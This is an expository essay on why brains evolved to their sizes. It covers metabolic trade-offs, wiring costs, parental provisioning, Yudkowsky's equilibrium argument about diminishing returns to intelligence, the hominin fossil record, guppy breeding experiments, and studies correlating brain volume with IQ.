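Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, noted that large-brained mammals don't have unusually high resting metabolic rates. If the total is fixed, the extra energy for a larger brain has to come from another organ. The gut and liver use about as much energy as the brain, and humans have a small gut for a primate of their size. Aiello and Wheeler therefore proposed that a smaller gut had offset the energy use of a larger brain.

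Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this with organ weights from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, or smaller versions of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, but did have less body fat. They suggest that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, because fat stores energy and a larger brain helps an animal keep finding food. Humans can have both because carrying fat doesn't hamper their walking very much.

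This result rules out the gut trade-off as a general rule for mammals. It's weaker evidence about human ancestors, and National Geographic noted at the time that primates, especially humans, could still be a special case. Navarrete and colleagues think our ancestors secured a steadier food supply and diverted energy from movement, growth and reproduction.

Studies of children support the claim about growth. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined scans of the brain's glucose use with scans of its volume. At birth, the brain's glucose use equaled 53% of resting metabolism in boys and 60% in girls. It peaked in childhood at about 66% of resting metabolism, or 43% of a child's daily energy needs. PsyPost reports that this peak occurs at age four. Older estimates, which Judaš and colleagues cite, had put the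 brain's share at 87% in newborns and only 44% at age five.

Children's bodies grew most slowly at the ages when their brains used the most glucose, and growth sped up again as the brain's demand fell. The timing fits a trade-off between brain and body but doesn't prove one, because slow growth might have other advantages, such as reducing how much food a child needs while learning to find it.

Humans also use more energy in total than other apes. In 2016 researchers reported measuring the energy use of people and captive apes by giving them water containing rare isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes left their bodies. After adjustment for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. At 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, a human brain uses about 350 kcal a day more than a chimpanzee's.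 The extra energy could cover that difference, although some of it must also support the higher human birth rate. Aiello and Wheeler's assumption that total energy use is fixed therefore doesn't hold for humans.

Someone still has to find the additional food. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long a primate would have to spend eating raw food each day. They estimated that a body of M kilograms uses 70·M^0.75 kcal a day and takes in 25.35·M^0.526 kcal for each hour of feeding. For a brain with N billion neurons, the number of hours is:

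h = (70·M^0.75 + 6·N) / (25.35·M^0.526)

A 65-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about 1,600 kcal a day for the body and 516 for the brain. At an intake of 228 kcal an hour, meeting that need takes 9.3 hours of feeding a day. Doubling the number of neurons raises this to 11.6 hours. Each additional billion neurons adds about a minute and a half for this person, but could add as much as an hour for a small primate.

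Because energy needs rise faster with body size than hourly intake does, very large primates have little energy to spare for their brains. The model gives the largest number of neurons that each feeding time can support, and the body size at which a primate reaches it:

| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons possible | Body mass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
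| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel doubt that apes can feed for much more than eight hours a day over long periods. Orangutans already lose weight when fruit is scarce, and doubling an orangutan's neurons would require another 180 kcal a day. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have had to feed for more than eight hours a day. The two researchers therefore think cooking allowed human brains to keep growing, because it makes food easier to chew and digest.

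The model reproduces the feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans well, but this is partly circular because Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated hourly intake by dividing each species' calculated energy needs by the hours it spends feeding. The model also makes intake depend on body size alone, so a cleverer primate gets no more food per hour than a less clever one of the same weight. This leaves out one of the main benefits that could offset the energy a larger brain uses.

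Diet could matter as much as cooking. National Geographic notes that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take a long time to provide enough energy, and that a shift to meat and fat might have been enough for human ancestors. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel answer a similar suggestion by saying that raw meat is hard to chew. Their calculation is good evidence that humans could not live like other apes, but it can't show which change in diet made the difference. None of these limits on food and digestion applies to computers.

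### Connecting more neurons

The cell bodies of cortical neurons lie in the grey matter, a folded sheet on the outside of the brain. The white matter beneath it consists mainly of axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others. Many of these axons have a fatty coating called myelin, which gives white matter its colour.

White matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. *The human and mammalian cerebrum scale by computational power and information resistance* (de Lussanet, 2018) finds that white matter volume rises with the surface area of the cortex to the power of about 1.5. Simple geometry can explain this. If the surface doubles, about twice as many neurons send out axons, and distances across the brain grow by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2). Twice as many axons, each 1.41 times as long, take up 2.8 times the space. Grey matter grows to only about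 2.2 times its original volume, because the cortex becomes only slightly thicker. White matter uses about a third as much energy as the same volume of grey matter, so the extra wiring adds proportionally more to the brain's volume than to its energy use.

Even with all this wiring, each neuron in a larger brain connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, estimates that the number of synapses per neuron grows only as the number of neurons to the power of 0.1. Doubling the neurons therefore gives each one about 7% more synapses but almost halves the chance that any two are directly connected. To keep that chance the same, each neuron would need twice as many synapses, and the whole brain would need four times as many.

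Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, distances across it grow by 26%. Thicker axons could make up for this, since signal speed in axons with myelin is proportional to diameter. But doubling an axon's diameter quadruples its cross-sectional area, so an axon twice as long that delivers its signals in the same time takes up eight times the volume.

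In his 2007 paper, Karbowski cites limited evidence that the diameter of the axons joining the two hemispheres grows only as brain volume to the power of 0.07. If so, doubling the volume would make signals travel about 5% faster, but they would still take about 20% longer to cross the larger brain. de Lussanet instead assumes that axons thicken enough to keep crossing times roughly constant. Larger brains would then avoid most of the delay, but their axons would take up more space.

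Karbowski combines these costs into an argument about the physical limits of brains. He supposes that a powerful brain needs many specialized areas, plenty of connections between them and short delays. If K is the number of areas, Q the chance that two areas are connected and τ the average delay, the ratio of white matter to grey matter follows this relation, where V is the volume of grey matter:

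white/grey ∝ V^(−0.1) · K³ · Q^1.5 / τ²

With the same volume of grey matter, doubling the number of areas without losing connections or speed would take eight times the white matter. Halving the signal delay alone would take four times as much. Shorter axons would save space, but signals would have to pass through more neurons, and synapses use a lot of energy. Brains therefore have to compromise between connections, speed, space and energy.

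There is some evidence that evolution has kept the brain's wiring short. Karbowski describes a study that compared every possible arrangement of 11 areas in the macaque's prefrontal cortex and found that the real one has the shortest total wiring. Areas also connect mostly to their neighbours. The chance that two areas are connected hardly falls as brains get larger, so a larger brain can stay well connected overall even though most pairs of neurons have no direct link.

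de Lussanet goes further and argues that the largest brains work more like clusters of local processors than like a single one. In his model, still more long-range connections would make the flow of information less efficient. The model has only one adjustable number, yet it predicts how cortical surface grows with brain volume across 37 data points better than an ordinary power law does.

But a good fit to the shape of brains doesn't show that information flow determined the shape. The model also assumes that every square millimetre of cortex contains the same number of neurons, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that primates and even-toed ungulates with similar cortical surfaces have very different numbers of neurons.

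The growth of white matter is well established, but it is uncertain whether human brains are close to a physical limit. Elephant and orca brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, so wiring doesn't make brains of that size impossible. But these animals probably have far fewer cortical neurons than humans, so they don't show how well a brain with 30 billion cortical neurons would work.

Any large computing system has to move information between its parts, but the time and wiring this takes differ greatly between brains and computers. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, while light in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time. Many processors can also share one cable, whereas an axon carries signals from only one neuron. Computers can still lose time waiting for data, especially when many chips work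 on one problem, but the size at which this becomes serious depends on the computer's design and can't be calculated from brains.

### Growing and training a larger brain

A young animal's brain needs energy before it can help the animal find food. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "bootstrapping problem". Young mammals have large brains for their bodies, and forming and pruning synapses uses even more energy. They are also less skilled than adults and more likely to die from predators or disease. The larger the adult brain, the longer a young animal would run short of energy if it had to feed itself.

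Parents can supply the energy a growing brain needs through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food. In many vertebrates, brain growth slows sharply when this support ends. A study of 1,176 bird species found that species that provide for their young longer tend to have larger brains. Mammals have larger brains for their body size in species where fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young, and the link is stronger for fathers' help than for help from others.

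In the bird study, the usual correlations between brain size and features such as group size almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for parental support. Social life may have mattered less for brain evolution than many biologists thought. Alternatively, the same abilities may help birds manage social life and feed their young, with parental support being easier to measure.

*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) extended the comparison to 2,580 species, including fish, amphibians and reptiles. In mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives, species with larger newborns for their body size also had larger brains. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies had larger brains, and the two effects reinforced each other. In a colder body, overall energy use falls more than the brain's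 energy use does, so the brain takes up a larger share of the total.

Song and colleagues found that resting metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in birds or mammals after they accounted for body temperature and newborn size. Humans' high energy use therefore isn't an example of a general rule that a faster metabolism produces a larger brain. How much energy parents can put into each offspring seems to matter more. These findings are correlations between species, and the team had too little data to test the effect of metabolic rate in cold-blooded animals.

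Slow development also limits reproduction. Larger-brained species generally mature later and have fewer young. In an unpublished analysis of 18 primate species, van Schaik and colleagues found that a larger share of young survive to breeding age in species with relatively large brains, even though they take longer to reach it. Better survival could partly offset the delay, but the sample is small, and the young may survive because their parents protect them. Weighing the benefits of a larger brain against these drawbacks, and against those of difficult births, requires considering natural selection as a whole.

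A larger brain might also need longer to learn. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) bases this hypothesis on artificial networks, where the computation needed for training grows with the square of their size. By this reasoning, if an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. Artificial networks often improve slowly for most of their training and quickly near the end, so a person with the larger brain might do worse than other people for the first 40 or 50 years before overtaking them.

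The figure of 60 years assumes that four times the computation takes four times as long. But a brain with twice as many neurons can also do about twice as much at once, so it should need only twice as long, or 30 years. The rule also fits chimpanzees poorly. They have about a third as many neurons as humans, so they would be fully trained in less than two years by Gros's rule and in about five by the corrected one, but they don't reach adulthood until their early teens. Adulthood also depends on how fast the body grows, so this isn't a clean test, but it doesn't support a steep rise in learning time. Gros acknowledges that energy needs, rather than training time, may explain the size of human brains.

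AI systems don't need parents to feed them, but training them still takes time and resources. AI developers can shorten training by using more chips at once, until communication between the chips slows the work.

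## What evolved brain sizes imply about marginal returns

If a bigger brain had always led to more surviving young than the same energy used elsewhere in the body, brains would have kept growing. The sizes that evolved are therefore evidence about marginal fitness returns, the extra reproductive success that one more unit of a resource would bring. But they reflect the benefits and drawbacks of brain tissue together, so a larger brain can evolve either because the benefits rose or because the drawbacks fell.

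### The equilibrium argument

An animal can use energy for its brain, its immune system, its muscles or its young. Suppose an extra kilocalorie a day would increase reproductive success more if it went to the immune system than if it went to the brain. Individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems then leave more descendants, and the average brain shrinks. Each further cut to the brain does more harm, while each addition to the immune system helps less. The shift ends when an extra kilocalorie would increase reproductive success equally in either. Yudkowsky borrows this reasoning from economics, in which a rational investor moves money between projects until the last dollar earns the same in each.

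A simple model shows what follows. Let F be the brain's net contribution to fitness and N its number of neurons:

F = bN^γ − cN

Here b is how valuable thinking is to the animal, and γ is how well the benefit holds up as neurons are added. The cost of each neuron, c, is the reproductive success that the same energy would have brought elsewhere. One more neuron adds a benefit of γbN^(γ−1), and F is greatest when this equals c. Solving for N gives the size that should evolve:

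N* = (γb/c)^(1/(1−γ))

Suppose better neural organisation doubles b and brain size then quadruples. This means 2^(1/(1−γ)) = 4, so 1/(1−γ) = 2 and γ = 0.5. At that value, doubling the number of neurons raises the benefit by 41%.

The formula gives an optimal size only if γ is between 0 and 1. If γ were above 1, each neuron would add more benefit than the last while imposing the same burden, and beyond a certain size, selection would enlarge the brain without limit. A species whose brain stays at a stable optimum must therefore face diminishing net fitness returns near that size. Brains can still grow over evolutionary time, because a change in b or c moves the optimum.

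However, a stable brain size doesn't show that extra neurons add less and less ability. The model assumes that every neuron places the same burden on the animal. If the burden per neuron rises as brains grow, for example because of wiring or difficult births, brain size can stabilize even when each neuron adds as much ability as the one before.

### Yudkowsky's inference from hominin brains

Yudkowsky considers a mutation that lets a hominin (a member of the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees) do the same thinking with 19% of its energy instead of 20%. If the hominin can already outwit a deer and thinking better would bring no further benefit, the best use of the mutation is a smaller brain. But if more thinking is still valuable, each unit of brain is now more useful than before, and the brain should grow.

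Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can raise total spending on light because people buy so much more of it. Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky thinks their organisation improved at the same time. He concludes that the gains in fitness from more thinking did not diminish sharply, and neither did the gains in thinking from larger brains.

The model gives "sharply" a more exact meaning. If an improvement lets each neuron do e times as much, the benefit becomes b(eN)^γ and the best brain size changes by a factor of e^(γ/(1−γ)). When e is 2, the brain doubles if γ is 0.5 and grows by 26% if γ is 0.25. If the benefit instead rises with the logarithm of eN, the best size doesn't change. If the benefit levels off towards a ceiling, as a constant minus 1/(eN) does, the brain shrinks by 29% when e is 2. So if more efficient neurons were the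 only change, brain growth implies that fitness returns diminished more slowly than they would under a logarithm.

In this version, the exponent γ also has to be about 0.67, instead of 0.5, for the brain to quadruple when each neuron does twice as much. We can't tell from the fossils which description of "better organisation" is right, and Yudkowsky himself says that we can learn very little from the fourfold growth about the shape of the curve.

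He also points out that hominins became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size, and uses this against the argument that machines can't greatly surpass humans because each equal step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. This is good evidence against the most extreme versions of that argument, but not against a logarithmic relation as such. A fourfold increase is two doublings, and two equal steps in ability could have been enough if culture accounted for the rest of the difference.

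Yudkowsky also argues that if improvements had become much harder to find, the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. In that case, chimpanzees or some other species should also have had time to start catching up. He admits that named fossils are arbitrary markers and that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over that period.

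Population genetics puts a lower bound on these returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2·ln(P)/s generations in a population of P. With 500,000 individuals, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 26,000. If improvements to the brain had come to add almost no fitness, brains would have nearly stopped evolving. But the bound applies to fitness, and a mutation can raise fitness a lot while adding little ability.

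### Other explanations for the growth

Competition for mates is one reason that gains in fitness can differ from gains in ability. Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males learned strategies for beating rivals. Larger brains held more strategies but made survival less likely. For thousands of generations almost nothing changed, because the capacity to store strategies and the ability to learn them were each useless without the other. Once both were present, brains grew rapidly until the lower chance of survival stopped further growth.

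Males in this simulation reproduced by outdoing other males, so a small lead in ability could bring many more offspring. When Gavrilets and Vose cut the number of females that the most successful male could fertilise from 20 to 5, the brain's evolved capacity fell from 57.0 strategies to 47.5. The strategies also became simpler over time, because simple ones spread faster. Yudkowsky accepts that runaway sexual selection of this kind would inflate the fitness return on intelligence. A machine working on a scientific problem would not get this extra return from being slightly better than its rivals.

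The value of thinking could also have changed without any change in the brain. Stone tools, fire and language all gave clever individuals more ways to use their intelligence. In the model, each would raise b just as better neural organisation does, so brain growth can't show which of these causes raised it.

Cheaper energy is the simplest alternative. Only the ratio b/c appears in the formula for N*, so halving the cost of a neuron has exactly the same effect as doubling the value of thinking. Cooking or a better diet could have enlarged the brain with no change in how well it worked. The exponent that we infer from a fourfold increase depends entirely on how much the ratio changed:

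| Rise in b/c | γ that gives fourfold growth | Gain in benefit from doubling the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.71 | 63% |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 41% |
| 3 times | 0.21 | 15% |

Nobody has measured b/c for any extinct hominin. The estimate of γ also depends on whether we measure brain size or count cortical neurons. If b/c doubled, γ is 0.50 for a fourfold difference in size, but 0.24 for the 2.5-fold difference in cortical neurons.

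A published economic model has the same ambiguity. Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, lets families with larger brains gather more food but also need more of it. Food output rises in a straight line with brain size, and the energy need rises with its square. If S is brain size relative to *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, the best size satisfies:

S² + 2S/p = R

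The number p measures how much a larger brain helps in getting food, and R rises as brain tissue requires less energy. Chu holds R fixed, at 10 in the main example, and finds that p must rise from 0.22 to 0.92 for the brain to reach modern human size, 2.26 times that of *Homo habilis*. He concludes that better hunting and gathering drove the growth. This conclusion depends on holding R fixed, because if p stays at 0.22, the same equation gives the same growth when R rises from 10 to about 25, which corresponds to a 61% fall in the energy brain tissue requires.

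### The fossil record

Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. Most of the ranges below are Chu's.

| Hominin | Volume inside the skull | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | about 450 cm³ | 3.5 to 2 million years ago |
| *Homo habilis* | 550–690 cm³ | 2.8 to 1.7 million years ago |
| *Homo ergaster* | 700–900 cm³ | 2 to 1.4 million years ago |
| *Homo erectus* | 600–1,250 cm³ | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago |
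| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,100–1,400 cm³ | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago |
| Neanderthals | 1,200–1,750 cm³ | 430,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 1,400 cm³ on average | from 300,000 years ago |

Not every lineage followed the trend. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cm³ but made sophisticated tools. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* also lists *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa at the same time as Neanderthals and had a brain of 465–610 cm³. A small brain was evidently still best for some hominins long after others had evolved much larger ones.

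Researchers disagree about when the growth took place. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) fits a line with several bends to nearly 1,000 skulls from the past 10 million years. Converted into percentages, its estimates are that brains grew by 7% per million years until 2.1 million years ago, then at a rate of 124% per million years until 1.5 million years ago, and 55% per million years after that. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) also finds rapid growth between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, but then no clear trend until 700,000 years ago, when growth resumed.

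Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as for traits in living wild populations. Among people today, one standard deviation is roughly a tenth of average brain size. Steps of 0.15 standard deviations, all upward, would triple the brain in about 75 generations, or less than 2,000 years. The real increase took more than two million years, so most of the steps must have cancelled out. Selection could probably have enlarged the brain much faster if a larger one had been worth having. This fits an optimal brain size that moved slowly, and it supports Yudkowsky's view that size alone was not what held hominins back.

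Hominin brains could have grown within species, or in jumps when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tested this with 285 skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). Because the age, body mass and species of many fossils are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different plausible family tree. After accounting for body mass, they found that later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size.

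The trend was also steeper in more recent species, and steepest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues consider this consistent with a feedback loop between brain size and culture, like the one Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated. With such a loop, b in the equilibrium model would keep rising as N rises. The acceleration does not mean that each extra neuron brought more than the last under fixed conditions, because conditions were changing throughout.

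Gradual growth counts against the idea that a few sudden redesigns of the brain each made a much larger size worthwhile. However, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that the record contains too many long periods without change to be explained by processes within species. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Püschel and colleagues analysed brain size relative to body mass and let each species have its own trend, whereas the other paper uses volumes across regions and periods. Many species are also known from only a handful of skulls, too few to show whether their brains were growing.

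### Has the human brain stopped growing, or shrunk?

DeSilva and colleagues found a third change in the trend in human brain size about 3,000 years ago, after which brains shrank 50 times as fast as they had once grown. At the estimated rate, brains would have lost about 11% of their volume since then. Smaller bodies explain at most a fifth of the loss. The team suggests that people could manage with smaller brains once they stored knowledge in writing and made decisions as groups. They compare people to ants, because the demands on each individual may be lower in a colony that makes decisions collectively.

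In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same skulls and found no decrease. More than half of the skulls dated from the most recent 100 years, and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the change supposedly happened. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. The recent group included 165 skulls from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through that transition. The recent group's average of 1,297 cm³ was also below other worldwide estimates of about 1,340 to 1,460 cm³.

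When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls within each century, the bend at 3,000 years disappeared. They concluded that human brain size has been stable for 300,000 years. Their objection to the date is convincing because few skulls come from the critical period, but their evidence for stability is weaker. Averaging by century gives one ancient skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. DeSilva's team has since replied and still holds that brains shrank within the past 10,000 years. Several older studies also report smaller brains since the last ice age.

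Even the end of growth is hard to date, since Gingerich's last phase of increase continues until 10,000 years ago. But nobody in this dispute claims that brains have grown since then. Yudkowsky infers that either the fitness return on thinking or the cognitive return on brain size has levelled off. The fitness return could have levelled off because shared knowledge lets less able people benefit from other people's discoveries. In that case, larger brains could still make people much better scientists, even though they no longer led to more children.

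### Neanderthals and the birth canal

Neanderthals show that a human-like body can support a larger brain than ours. Skulls from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 400,000 years old, average 1,241 cm³, and some Neanderthals from the past 100,000 years reached 1,600–1,700 cm³. Neanderthals still disappeared, and many researchers have supposed that *Homo sapiens* outsmarted them.

A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026), gives reason to doubt this. Tom Schoenemann and colleagues estimated the volumes of more than a dozen brain regions from the inner surface of skulls, and compared Neanderthals with modern people of Han Chinese and European descent. For several regions, the two modern groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from modern humans. Schoenemann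 thinks that Neanderthals would fall comfortably within the modern range of ability, and that interbreeding absorbed them into a much larger population.

Naomichi Ogihara, who co-wrote a 2018 study that used a similar method and found a smaller cerebellum in Neanderthals, disagrees in part. He accepts that interbreeding mattered but argues that even a tiny average difference in ability could add up over many generations. Neither study can settle the question, because skull shape is an indirect guide to the brain regions inside, and a region's volume is only weakly related to ability.

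Neanderthals are therefore poor evidence that larger brains bring no extra ability, since fitness also depends on other things. In one version of Chu's model, larger families gather food more efficiently, and a smaller-brained group can replace a larger-brained one simply because it started with more people.

A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody is born with a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would bring superintelligence. But he doubts that humans are right at the limit, because many people with above-average heads are born safely and Neanderthals had larger brains. The birth canal also limits head size only at birth, when the brain is less than a third of its adult size, so adult brains could become larger by growing more after birth. That would take more food and a longer childhood, so the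 birth canal is one of several constraints on brain size.

If difficult births did stop brain growth, we can infer little from the stable size of the human brain about what more neurons would add. In the model, c would rise steeply at the limit while the benefit of another neuron was still high. This is the main reason we can't use the end of human brain growth to infer an upper bound on the returns available to AI, which faces no such limit.

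### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Breeding experiments can show what happens when brain size changes and the environment stays the same, which fossils can't. In 2013 Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies, a small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% bigger than in the small-brained lines.

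The researchers then trained the fish to find food by telling two symbols from four. Large-brained females learned this better than small-brained ones, but males showed no difference. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced about 19% fewer young in their first brood. The smaller guts match Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis, though the trade-off doesn't hold generally across mammals.

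Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether one learning task was good evidence of better cognition. Later tests mostly supported a cognitive advantage for large-brained fish. Large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female, and in a cell count, large-brained females had more neurons at about the same density. In a 2020 experiment, researchers repeatedly switched which of two options brought food. Fish with larger brains learned and remembered better, but they were no better at adopting an efficient strategy for the switches. Most of these tests used fish from the original selection lines, so the results don't independently replicate the breeding experiment.

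The team also put guppies in artificial streams with a predator for five months. Large-brained females had 13.5% higher survival than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to male survival. Multiplying the two results for females, 19% fewer young and 13.5% better survival, gives about 8% lower fitness for the large-brained line. This estimate is very rough because it combines one brood in the laboratory with five months in a stream. But near an equilibrium, we should expect a small net effect made up of a large loss and a large gain. The net loss would be larger with fewer predators, and more predators might turn it into a gain.

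The guppy selection experiment is the clearest evidence in this field that enlarging a brain can itself improve learning. It compared only two brain sizes that were close together, so it can't show how the returns change as brains get larger. The selected fish may also have differed in other ways, because genes that enlarge the brain can affect other traits.

### Simulating the evolution of a human-sized brain

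In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model that predicts brain size in kilograms. It tracks how a female divides her energy from birth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which she uses to obtain energy in four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding food with a partner, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair.

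A mix of 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups best reproduced the brain and body size of *Homo sapiens*. For Neanderthals, the best mix was 80% solitary and 20% cooperative. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) explains that cooperation led to smaller brains in the model because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals started an arms race, but the large brains it produced used too much energy to last.

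These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the values that gave the right adult sizes, so matching those sizes does not test the model. Comparisons with evidence the model was not fitted to have given mixed results. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compared its predictions with fossils. Starting from something like *Homo habilis*, the simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reached their full brain size within about 1.1 million years, much sooner than in the fossil record. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. But the model correctly predicts that larger-brained species take longer to finish growing their brains.

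In his 2024 paper, González-Forero also concludes that the large human brain was a by-product. He assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on a female's egg-producing follicles, so selection in his model acts directly on the follicles and never on the brain. The brain evolves to be larger because the same genetic changes that enlarge it also lead to more follicles later in life. This differs less from the equilibrium argument than it seems to, because a larger brain still makes up for the energy it uses by bringing in energy that later supports reproduction. If cleverer individuals were also less likely to die, selection would act on the brain directly.

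The model's energy equations make adult skill proportional to adult brain mass, so each added gram of brain tissue adds the same amount of skill. In the main simulation, the brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, and skill roughly doubled. But each increase in skill brings in less additional energy than the last. Human-sized brains evolved when these energy returns diminished weakly, but not when they diminished strongly.

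That agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion that returns diminished, but not sharply. González-Forero proposes that accumulated culture could keep returns from falling quickly, because a skilled individual always has more to learn from others. The model doesn't simulate culture, so this is a conjecture.

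## Brain size and intelligence among humans

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about 0.24. Brain size varies far less among people than across species, but human brains share nearly the same design. Comparing people is therefore a better test of the effect of size alone than comparing humans with chimpanzees or elephants.

### Why the estimate fell

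Early researchers had to estimate brain size from the outside of the head, and some used school or university results in place of intelligence tests. From the late 1980s, researchers could use MRI to measure the volume of living brains accurately. In 1991 Lee Willerman and three colleagues reported a correlation between brain size and intelligence of 0.51 among 20 male students and 0.33 among 20 female students. In 2005 Michael McDaniel combined the results for 1,530 healthy people and estimated a correlation of 0.33.

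Ten years later, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, asked other researchers for their unpublished results. Including these and studies of patients lowered the estimated correlation to 0.24. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are bigger brains smarter?*, note that the correlation in this collection was 0.30 among published results and 0.17 among unpublished ones.

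Small samples help explain the difference. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research*, found that the median study of intelligence had 60 participants. With 60 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.24, every significant result from a study of that size overstates it, and researchers who publish only significant results will inflate the average published correlation.

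Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argued that the 2015 estimate of 0.24 was too low because, they said, it mixed healthy people with patients and did not correct for range restriction. Many studies recruit students, whose IQs vary less than those of the whole population, and this weakens any correlation with IQ. If the standard deviation in a sample is 12 points instead of 15, an observed correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 0.30 in the population. Gignac and Bates also found higher correlations in studies with longer and more varied tests, and concluded that the true figure was about 0.40.

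Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tested how much such choices matter. They collected 194 samples with 26,764 people and tried 432 reasonable combinations of which samples to include and how to analyse them. The estimated correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.24, or 0.29 after correction for range restriction. Better tests did give higher correlations, but the choices Gignac and Bates preferred now gave 0.34 instead of 0.40, because newer studies had found weaker relationships.

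The UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million volunteers, avoids most of these problems because it scans thousands of people in the same way. Nave and colleagues analysed 13,608 of those scanned, following a plan registered in advance. After controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on a two-minute reasoning test of 13 questions.

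Such a short test is unreliable. When people took it twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, and this noise hides part of the relationship with brain size. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability:

true correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Dividing by the square root of the test's reliability, 0.60, raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25. Nave and colleagues report 0.32 because they divide by the reliability itself. Even 0.25 may be slightly too high, since they averaged the scores of people who had taken the test more than once, which already removes some of the noise.

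*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used a better set of tests. Participants completed patterns, matched symbols to numbers, answered reasoning questions and connected letters and numbers in alternating order. The researchers estimated g from what the four scores had in common, which removes much of the noise in each test. The correlation between g and brain volume was 0.28.

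| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Willerman and colleagues, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 (men), 0.33 (women) |
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33, corrected for range restriction |
| Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31, or about 0.40 for the best tests |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| Cox and colleagues, 2019 | 18,426 | 0.28 |
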